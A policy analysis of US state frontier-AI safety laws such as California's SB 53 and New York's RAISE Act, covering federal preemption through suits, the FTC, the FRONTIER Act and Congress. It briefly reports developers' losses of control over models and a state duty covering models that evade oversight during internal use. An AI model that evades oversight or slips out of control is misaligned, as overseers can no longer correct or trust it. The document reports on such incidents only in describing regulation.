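Although the repeal came soon after the suit, Colorado's leaders had doubted the law from the beginning. Polis expressed reservations when he signed the original in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed its start from February to June 2026. The court's order mentions a possible replacement, so the parties knew in April that one might be coming. The federal challenge probably made the old law harder to defend, but the state might have weakened it anyway.

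The equal protection argument would be of little use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither law requires developers to treat groups of people in any particular way. The court had to let the United States join the Colorado case because the Civil Rights Act gives the government a right to join certain equal protection cases. That right would not cover a suit over SB 53 based only on free speech or interstate commerce.

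### Utah drops its bill

Utah's HB 286 was much closer to SB 53. Its author, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked in technology sales at Google, gave it SB 53's compute threshold and almost the same revenue threshold for the heaviest duties. The bill, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days, and would have allowed whistleblowers to sue. Unlike SB 53, it would also have required a child protection plan for chatbots with at least a million monthly users that minors were likely to access.

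On 12 February 2026, the White House office that deals with state governments wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable". A Utah House committee had approved the bill with no votes against, but it then died in the Senate.

The administration could not sue over a bill that was not yet law, so it had no other way to stop HB 286. Calling the bill unfixable also left Fiefia nothing to negotiate. Hochul's objections to the original RAISE Act led to a narrower law, but HB 286 never became law.

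The letter probably contributed to the bill's failure, since a Republican White House sent it to a Republican Senate leader and the bill had faced no opposition in committee. The evidence is not conclusive, because many bills die in state senates for reasons that no one records. The letter is also hard to reconcile with the executive order, which calls for a federal law that would leave state child safety rules alone, yet the White House rejected a bill that included a child protection plan, apparently without offering to save that part.

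In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent, and he will take a seat in the Utah Senate. He also signed a letter that month in which 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws. His win suggests that a Republican can sponsor HB 286 and still have a political career, though it does not show that voters wanted the bill.

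### States that kept their laws

In May 2026, Minnesota banned AI services that turn a real person's picture into a sexual image, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in late July, claiming that the ban restricted free speech, and Minnesota defended the law in court. The Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The department argued that the state had written the law so broadly that it also covered "constitutional and productive conduct" (quoted in The New Republic, *Trump's DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right to Turn*).

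The judge refused to block the law on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not decide whether the ban violated the First Amendment, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, and xAI appealed the same day. The law remains in force. It had passed the state Senate unanimously and the House with one vote against, as CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit* notes, so the state's politicians had little reason to back down.

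The states with frontier safety laws also kept legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed his order. Illinois enacted its own law the following July, and California has since added to its rules. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the Computer & Communications Industry Association had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The trade group, like the White House, complained about fragmented rules.

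Federal pressure seems to have worked where state leaders were already unsure of their law, as in Colorado, or belonged to the president's party, as in Utah. It achieved little where a law had broad support or a Democratic governor wanted it. These are only a few cases, and they exclude any bills that lawmakers never introduced because they expected a fight with the federal government. If party loyalty is what matters, there will be fewer states that the White House can persuade in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won six more governorships in November 2026, for a total of 30.

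The threat of a suit can also discourage a state from enforcing its law before any judge rules. Colorado agreed to suspend enforcement within weeks of being sued, and a state with a small legal staff might do the same even if it expected to win. How much California and New York should worry depends on the strength of the arguments against their laws.

### The FTC and truthful outputs

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement that applies this rule to AI. The FTC argues that people expect accurate and objective answers from an AI system, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers the system towards an ideological goal. It also argues that federal law displaces any state law that forces a company to do this, because the state law conflicts with the federal ban on deception.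 The FTC used Colorado's AI Act as its example, although Governor Polis had signed the act's replacement seven weeks earlier.

According to Arnold & Porter (2026), the proposed statement distinguishes deliberate steering from hallucinations, the false statements models produce because of technical limits. Hallucinations alone would not break the law. In the proposal, the FTC also concedes that the FTC Act has no clause expressly displacing state law, so it must rely on implied preemption.

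EPIC (2026) answered that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a law that protects consumers, and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws. The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, and other groups argued in a joint comment that only Congress could displace the state laws, and that the FTC would violate the First Amendment if it decided which AI outputs were accurate enough. Miller and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* that even people who favour preemption doubted the plan.

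Even on the theory's own terms, the conduct is deceptive only if the company hides it. A company could therefore obey both the state and the FTC by telling users how the state law affected its system's answers.

The statement also carries little legal weight. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that the FTC framed it as guidance, not a rule. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient sue a drug company under state law and gave no weight to the federal drug regulator's bare assertion that federal law preempted such suits. A court would probably treat the FTC's view of Colorado's law similarly, and no court has yet endorsed that view.

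This theory applies poorly to SB 53 and the RAISE Act because neither requires a developer to change a truthful answer. The statutes let a developer decide whether its model refuses questions about nerve agents, then require it to describe its safeguards publicly. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, a duty of the same kind as the one in Section 5.

### Interstate commerce

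One objection in the executive order is that states sometimes regulate beyond their borders. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) identified the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional limits on state interference with interstate trade, as one of the main grounds for the suits envisaged in the order.

The case against SB 53 would be roughly that California's rules also govern how a developer works in Texas, because the developer trains one model, sells it across the country, and cannot realistically keep a separate safety process for California. If several states passed different laws, the developer would have to satisfy all of them, so the strictest state's rules would in effect apply nationwide.

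In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, farmers made a very similar argument against California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs. They said the ban should be invalid simply because it would reshape farms far from California. All nine justices rejected such a rule. Many ordinary state laws have large effects elsewhere, and the Court's earlier decisions had mostly struck down laws that favoured local businesses.

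In that decision, six justices left room for a company to argue that a law's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits, even if the law treats everyone alike. The pork producers lost on that argument too, but the majority could not agree on why. Some justices thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. California's case for SB 53 would be easier, because protecting people from mass casualties is a conventional use of state power.

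SB 53 also does not protect local companies from outside competition. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so California is regulating its own industry at least as much as anyone else's. The burden is modest because the law allows any model to be sold. Where state rules differ, as on incident-report deadlines, a company can usually meet the stricter one.

KPMG thinks the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois could become a national standard in practice. That would weaken the complaint that state laws create a patchwork, but it would also support the objection that a few states are making policy for the whole country. After *Ross*, that objection is better suited to Congress than to a court.

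No court has applied these rules to a frontier safety law. The shutdown powers Newsom has proposed would be harder to defend than SB 53. If California ordered a company to stop a training run in Texas, it would directly control conduct in another state, rather than influence it through the conditions for selling in California.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects people and companies from government orders to speak, as well as orders to be silent. SB 53 compels speech because it makes developers publish documents. Rules requiring nutrition labels and financial reports also compel speech, and courts uphold most such rules. How strictly a court reviews a rule depends on what the rule requires a company to say.

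When a state requires a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its product or service, courts usually apply a lenient test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). The state needs a reasonable purpose, and the disclosure must not be unduly burdensome. Other rules on commercial speech must pass a stricter intermediate test. Laws that compel noncommercial speech normally face strict scrutiny. Few laws survive this test, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to serve it.

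The most dangerous precedent for SB 53 is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. A California law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report to the state on their rules for posts, including whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The state called this a transparency measure. The court held that the reports on these categories probably compelled non-commercial speech, because they made companies express opinions on controversial subjects. It applied strict scrutiny and found that those parts of the law would probably fail. California later settled and agreed not to enforce them.

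A developer could argue that SB 53 does the same. The law requires a developer's framework to set out when the company considers a model capable of causing a catastrophe. Experts disagree on this judgement, and a company that publishes it is not advertising anything. SB 53 also requires much more explanation than a nutrition label does.

California could reply that AB 587 was about companies' views on other people's lawful speech, while SB 53 is about the physical dangers of a company's own product. A bioweapon or an uncontrolled cyberattack is not a matter of political opinion in the way that hate speech is. California could add that SB 53 does not prescribe a position, since a company chooses its own thresholds and describes them in its own words. The first argument is persuasive, but the second is weaker because AB 587 also let companies choose their own definitions.

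A court would almost certainly uphold SB 53's requirement that developers state a model's release date and the languages it supports. Test results are also factual, although a developer might object to explaining what they mean. The framework's thresholds and the conclusions about catastrophic risk are more open to challenge because they are largely matters of judgement.

A reporting requirement can raise First Amendment problems even if the state keeps the reports confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made online services assess how their designs might expose children to harmful content and give the assessments to the state on request. The state had to keep the assessments confidential, but the court still found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment. To defend SB 53's confidential summaries of risk from internal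 use, California would again have to argue that assessing the danger of a weapon is different from assessing the danger of words and images.

xAI has already tested part of this argument against another California law. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of the data they used for training. xAI claims that this compels speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, treats the complaint as a preview of constitutional arguments that go beyond that statute. On trade secrets, SB 53 has an obvious answer, because it lets companies redact them.

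On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, 2026). But according to LawAI, Bernal reviewed the law more strictly than courts have traditionally reviewed disclosure rules for businesses, and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would succeed later in the case.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, took California's side in July. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that technology companies control the information about how their systems work, and that transparency laws give the public a way to judge them. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a decision later in the year. If the Ninth Circuit sides with xAI on a mere summary of training data, SB 53's demand for a company's views on catastrophic risk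 would look much more vulnerable. A win for California would help less, because a court could uphold a list of facts about data and still object to compelled judgements about danger.

The RAISE Act would face the same arguments, but New York is in the Second Circuit, which does not have to follow the Ninth Circuit's rulings. Courts could therefore uphold one law and strike down the other, even though their frameworks are nearly identical. A developer is the most likely plaintiff in either state, since the right not to speak belongs to the company, not the Justice Department. Such a suit could succeed even if the president revoked Executive Order 14365.

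## Congress: from a ten-year moratorium to a federal floor

Congress can displace a state AI law by passing a statute. Since 2025, members of Congress and the White House have proposed several ways to do this. The earliest proposal would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years without creating federal safety rules to replace them. The latest would impose stricter duties than SB 53 and let states impose even stricter ones. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026.

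### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models or systems. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money, an approach Trump's executive order later used. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was law yet. Under the House text, California and New York could still have enacted them but could not have enforced them until 2035.

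The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* attributes the moratorium's defeat to opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans. The margin overstates the Senate's support for state AI laws, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion there, voted to remove it once he had lost. Supporters of preemption then tried to attach it to the fiscal year 2026 defence bill and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

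### The White House framework and the June draft

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast reports that EPIC, the privacy group that also opposed the executive order, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The framework was only a recommendation, so its effect on SB 53 would depend on the statute Congress wrote.

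Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much more detailed proposal on 4 June. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, combined preemption with federal safety duties. For three years it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI.

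Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Federal duties would replace the state ones, and state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce them. Roll Call notes that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

Little of SB 53 or the RAISE Act would have remained as state law, but the largest developers would have had similar duties under federal law. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would still have had to publish safety frameworks. Tech Times reports that licensed outside bodies would have audited them twice a year, which neither California nor New York requires. Incident reports would have been due within 15 days, as in California, instead of the 72 hours New York allows.

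The draft's line between development and deployment would probably have led to lawsuits. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the draft preserved state authority over activities at or after a model's deployment. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, so California could have argued that this duty survived, even though the report describes tests done during development. The 203 state lawmakers who opposed the freeze in June warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast.

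Democrats and Republicans criticized the draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling". Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft could not be a basis for productive dialogue. Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft.

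### The FRONTIER Act's own duties

Obernolte and Trahan then broke up their draft. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

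The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tiers below it. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces California's revenue test with a combined test of revenue and spending on AI development. Both amounts include affiliates and cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties at this tier |
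|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Safety framework, annual compliance audit, registration, summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

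Many of these duties closely follow the state laws, but several go further. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which no California office can do under SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, the same as California's, but each day counts as a separate violation. A company that published its framework 30 days late could therefore owe up to $30 million.

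The bill's list of critical safety incidents is also much broader. It includes any theft of model weights and any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. Under this rule, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face attack, and perhaps many of the more than 80 losses of control that it admitted to California. But the bill does not define loss of control, so companies could argue over whether minor cases count.

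A licensed organisation would judge whether very large developers' safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months. That goes beyond Illinois's audit, which checks only whether a company follows the rules. But the bill defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model with very large expected benefits could pass while posing a substantial danger. The requirement would start only a year after Commerce licensed the first organisation able to take on the work, and would never start if Commerce licensed none.

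The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Violating an order could cost a developer $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. California's governor has proposed a similar power for his state, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act includes one.

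In other respects the bill is weaker than SB 53. It bans only misleading statements that a developer knowingly makes in a transparency report, while California's ban covers any materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The bill also "fails to provide any avenue for whistleblowers", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The June draft had included whistleblower protections.

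### What section 9(b) would displace

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of information about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it;
- audits and other outside checks related to catastrophic risk;
- reports to government about safety incidents, or about other events that bear on a model's potential for catastrophic harm.

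These are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. How much of the two laws would survive depends largely on the meaning of "new", which the bill does not define. If it covers only obligations created after the federal law takes effect, the existing laws would remain, but states could not expand them. California could not shorten its reporting deadline to 48 hours, and New York's DIGIT could not use its power to add reporting duties. If "new" covers anything beyond what federal law requires, states could keep only rules that duplicated the federal ones.

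The sponsors seem to have intended a broader effect. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says that the clause "is aimed at" state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The word "enforce" supports this reading, because a state enforces laws it already has. But a court would start with the statute's text, and a company could not be sure that a judge would follow a summary from one sponsor's office.

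California's duty to publish a framework clearly falls within the first area. If the clause applies to existing laws, California could no longer make a company publish one. The federal duty that would replace it starts a year after enactment, but section 9 has no delayed start, so for up to a year a developer might not have to publish a framework under either law.

New York's 72-hour deadline falls within the third area. Losing it would matter less, because the federal deadline is just as short and the federal list of incidents is longer. But reports would go to the Commerce Department instead of DIGIT. State attorneys general could opt in to receive copies, under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. If the Under Secretary never wrote the regulations, New York might have no way to get the reports.

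Illinois's audit requirement falls within the second area, and its wording is very close to that of the FRONTIER Act's own compliance audit. Illinois passed its law in July 2026, but the audits begin in 2028. Even on the reading most favourable to states, a company could argue that an obligation was still new if it had not begun when Congress acted.

Section 9(b) also protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, including developers on which the rest of the bill imposes no duties. Suppose a hypothetical developer, Elm, has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, earned $600 million last year and spent $700 million on AI over three years. SB 53 requires Elm to publish a framework. The FRONTIER Act does not, because Elm has spent less than $1 billion, and section 9(b) could stop California from requiring one. The Under Secretary could later raise the federal thresholds but not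 lower them, which could put more companies in Elm's position.

#### What states would keep

The bill's savings clauses let states keep four kinds of power. States could apply general laws that do not target AI developers, so Bonta's suit against OpenAI could continue. They could regulate people and companies that use or deploy AI, as long as they did not impose duties on developers over how they train, test or release models. They could protect children from AI-related harms and set rules for their own purchases. California could therefore refuse to buy AI from a company that does not publish a safety framework, although the company could give up the contract instead.

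SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because section 9(b) concerns disclosures and reports by developers, not employees. The clause also does not clearly cover a ban on dangerous releases like the one Hochul removed from the RAISE Act, because such a ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. It would be odd for Congress to stop a state from requesting a safety document but let it ban the model's release. A court might avoid that result by finding that a state ban conflicted with the Commerce Department's emergency powers.

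State attorneys general who opted in could sue to enforce most of the federal duties, but a state's case would have to wait if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations. This prevents two governments from pursuing one company for the same conduct. It also lets a federal administration take over a case and then pursue it weakly.

The narrower preemption won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that opposed the June draft, now supports the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation also considered it an improvement but still objected to the loss of state safeguards. The bill's preemption goes further than the draft's in one respect, since it has no expiry date and the draft's had a three-year limit. At a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose safety bill failed after the White House objected, warned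 that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) mistakenly attributes the three-year limit to the frontier bill.

### Trahan's proposal for a floor

On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would replace section 9(b) with what she calls "floor preemption". This would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal act and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast. She had not published the full text by the end of November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require developers to report more kinds of incidents, and would add disclosure and audit rules for AI that helps build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

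A floor is simple for the minimum wage because a court only has to compare two numbers. Safety laws differ in several ways, so one law can be stricter than another on some points and weaker on others. The table compares the three state rules with the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| State rule | Where the state is stricter | Where the FRONTIER Act is stricter |
|---|---|---|
| California's framework duty | Covers companies like Elm, and requires a framework to address models that evade oversight during internal use | Covers companies that spend heavily but earn little, has federal minimum requirements and counts each day as a separate violation |
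| New York's 72-hour deadline | Allows up to $3 million for each repeat violation | Covers thefts of weights and losses of control that hurt nobody, and counts each day as a separate violation |
| Illinois's audit | Also checks transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and misleading statements | Adds an assessment of whether very large developers' safeguards are adequate |

If a court compared each law as a whole, it might decide that the FRONTIER Act protects people better than SB 53 and displace California's framework duty. Elm would then have no framework duty at all. If the court compared individual rules instead, California could keep its duty for Elm, while federal law would cover Birch, the earlier invented company with $90 million in revenue, if Birch had spent at least $1 billion on AI. This approach would protect the public more, but companies would have to follow parts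 of several laws.

New York's deadline for reporting incidents is the same as the federal one, and its list of incidents is shorter. On that basis, federal law would preempt New York's rule. But New York could argue that a second report, sent to a state office with its own staff, adds protection in case the Commerce Department ignores the first. Whether that makes the rule "more protective" would depend on how Congress defined the term.

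Illinois has the best case for keeping its rule, because its audit covers more than the federal compliance audit. A developer could probably hire one auditor to do both. A very large developer, however, might argue that the federal assessment of its safeguards makes the state audit unnecessary.

Someone also has to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. If Congress left that decision to the courts, companies and states might not know for years which rules applied. If it left the decision to the Commerce Department, an administration that opposed state AI laws could declare most of them weaker. Congress could reduce both problems by defining "more protective" in detail. Federal medical privacy rules, for example, let "more stringent" state laws stand and list tests for deciding which ones qualify, such as whether a law gives patients greater access to their own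 records.

Alan Butler of EPIC proposed another approach at the December panel, which Keith covered. Congress would match the strongest state protections in federal law and leave any direct conflicts to ordinary conflict preemption. A court would then decide only whether a company could obey both laws and whether the state rule obstructed the federal one, without having to rank them. A company could easily send an incident report to both New York and the federal government, so those requirements would pass the first test.

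A floor would also affect states that have not yet legislated. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in the coming session. If he kept its 15-day deadline for incident reports, the federal 72-hour deadline would override it. The bill's whistleblower protections would be more likely to survive, unless Congress added strong protections of its own.

### A Democratic Congress and the president's veto

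In November 2026, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. From January, Democrats will lead the committees and decide which bills reach a vote, which makes another broad moratorium unlikely and gives Trahan's federal floor a better chance. In the essay *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, published on 1 December, Trahan (2026) argued that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to pass safeguards.

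Democrats have not yet agreed on a plan. McQue (2026) reports in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* that Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who usually votes with the Democrats, wants to ban the development of superintelligent AI. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because it could take work away from their own committees. Not all Democrats reject preemption, since three of them sponsored the July bill containing section 9(b).

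Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and a member will have to introduce it again.

The new majorities are also too small to pass a law without Republican help. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump could still veto the bill, and he has repeatedly argued that regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, and Democrats had 259 House seats, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Sanders told McQue that Trump "changes his mind every day" and so might still be persuaded on AI safety.

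A bipartisan group of state attorneys general urged Congress in September to regulate large AI models, so some Republicans outside Washington also want federal action. Attorneys general had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium. The two positions are consistent because the moratorium would have taken away state enforcement without creating federal duties, whereas a floor would give attorneys general federal duties to enforce and let them keep stronger state laws.

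If Trump vetoed such a bill, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would remain in force, and only the states could close the gaps in their incident rules.

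## Can state law stand in for federal oversight?

The argument that a few states can oversee frontier AI for the whole country has four steps:

- only a few companies build frontier models;
- most of them are based in California, or sell in California and New York;
- they will adopt one practice nationwide instead of a different one for each state;
- Congress can later copy the state rules that work.

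The argument is fairly convincing for rules that require developers to publish safety information. It does not extend to classified testing, export controls or treaties, which depend on powers and knowledge that states lack.

### A few companies and two large markets

There is good evidence that frontier development is concentrated. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says in *Toward a Federal Framework*, its comparison of state and international rules, that only a handful of companies have the computing power, expertise and money for it. Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS counted three models trained with more than 10^26 operations in May 2026, from two developers, xAI and OpenAI. Both this count and the Institute for Law & AI's count in January are probably too low.

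California's reach is also hard to dispute, and opponents of state regulation rely on it too. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* names OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic as companies based in the state and warns that California "could effectively dictate AI policy for the rest of the country". California produces 14.5 percent of US economic output, according to Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation*, so few developers could afford to give up their customers there. A developer that moved to Texas but kept selling in California would probably still have to publish the documents and file the reports that California requires.

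### One practice nationwide

Many frontier developers are likely to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. Kevin Frazier writes in the Yale Journal on Regulation that they would have little choice if a state regulated training itself. A pig farmer can build separate pens for the Californian market, but a developer cannot afford a separate training run for each state. Any change one state forced on a model would therefore reach customers everywhere.

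SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not tell developers how to train a model, so Frazier's point applies only indirectly. Developers have a simpler reason to adopt one practice for published documents, since people in Ohio can read an online framework as easily as people in California. OpenAI already uses one framework for both SB 53 and the European code. But incident reports and summaries of internal risk are confidential, and officials in Ohio have no right to see them.

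A practice that companies follow nationwide can also be weak. OpenAI and Anthropic each made fewer commitments in its SB 53 framework than in its voluntary policies, and these frameworks give people in other states no more legal protection than they give Californians.

### Laboratories of democracy

Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier safety bill failed in February, defended state laws at the 1 December panel that Keith covered. "These are laboratories of democracy," he said. He argued that states stepped in because Congress had not acted, and that state lawmakers of both parties can now test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on.

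The evidence that Congress will borrow from the states is strong. CSIS found that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft contained the same main duties as the state laws and took the idea of independent verification organisations from laws in Virginia and Connecticut. The White House also borrowed from the states in Trump's June 2026 order on frontier AI, which adopted a voluntary safety standard similar to the state model, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026).

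It is much less clear that Congress would be copying laws that work. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and California has announced no case under it, New York's law has not taken effect, and Illinois's audits are more than a year away. CSIS mainly shows which rules can pass. The strictest proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law.

The state experiments are not independent of each other either. CSIS attributes much of the similarity between state, federal and European rules to the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups working on all of them. It also suggests that the final SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moving towards its text.

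The phrase "laboratories of democracy" goes back to a 1932 dissent in which Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". That condition is hard to meet when every state uses the same models. If developers adopt one practice nationwide, a bad rule in California affects everyone, and there is no state without the rule to compare it with. States can still learn how to run such a law, such as whether New York's 72-hour deadline produces more useful reports than California's 15 days, or whether Illinois's auditors find violations that nobody else noticed.

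Bad ideas can also spread before anyone tests them. *AI Policy Contagion*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a California law requiring large online platforms to label AI-generated content. Newsom asked the legislature to fix the law before it took effect, warning of threats to privacy, but New York, Florida and Virginia had already taken up the idea. R Street objects to states requiring too much, but rules that require too little can spread the same way. New York and Illinois, for example, copied the narrow definition of a critical safety incident in California's frontier AI law.

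Federal pressure may also have reduced the number of states experimenting with AI law. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states passing them fell from 39 to 29. Some legislatures were still in session, and Republican states were only slightly less likely than Democratic ones to have passed a law, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline federal pressure caused.

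### Matching laws or stronger ones

OpenAI wants states to pass laws that match. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, calls this "reverse federalism" because the states would create a national standard before Congress does. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) says every state should require a safety framework with published risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. He argues that regulators would struggle to enforce a patchwork of rules, and that developers would spend money on complying with differences between states that could have gone to safety.

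The plan places more obligations on OpenAI than its critics might expect. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who in February had disputed OpenAI's reading of its own safety policy, was pleasantly surprised that the company endorsed Illinois's mandatory audits, according to a Politico report reproduced by Encode. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy* gives a more sceptical account of a lobbying campaign to make state rules as favourable to the company as possible. OpenAI could accept audits and still seek favourable rules, since the audits check its compliance with a framework it writes itself.

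The drawback of a common standard is that the law becomes hard to improve once several states have copied it. Lehane warns against "policy creep", and a state that wanted to correct the definition of an incident would have to depart from the common text.

According to Terms.Law (2026), a legal website, Anthropic has taken a different approach, supporting successively stronger bills so that each state raises the standard set by the one before. In Massachusetts, it backed a proposal that would make leading developers hire independent evaluators of catastrophic risk and have the state's attorney general enforce the requirement. So far, New York has weakened its bill to match SB 53, but Illinois then added an audit that neither California nor New York had kept.

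### The case for one rulebook

Technology companies would prefer Congress to set a single standard. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said at the December panel that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach", and that preemption was not an end in itself. His best example is online safety, where some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. A company cannot resolve this by following the stricter law. Schruers also expects different definitions of AI products to cause confusion, and fears that small businesses will withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult.

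These problems hardly arise under the frontier laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the California, New York and Illinois laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement. Small businesses also rarely train frontier models. The wider patchwork is smaller than the number of bills suggests. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* cites an Institute for Family Studies survey, which found that only 33 of the 276 state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. Many of the others funded research, set up task forces or clarified existing criminal laws.

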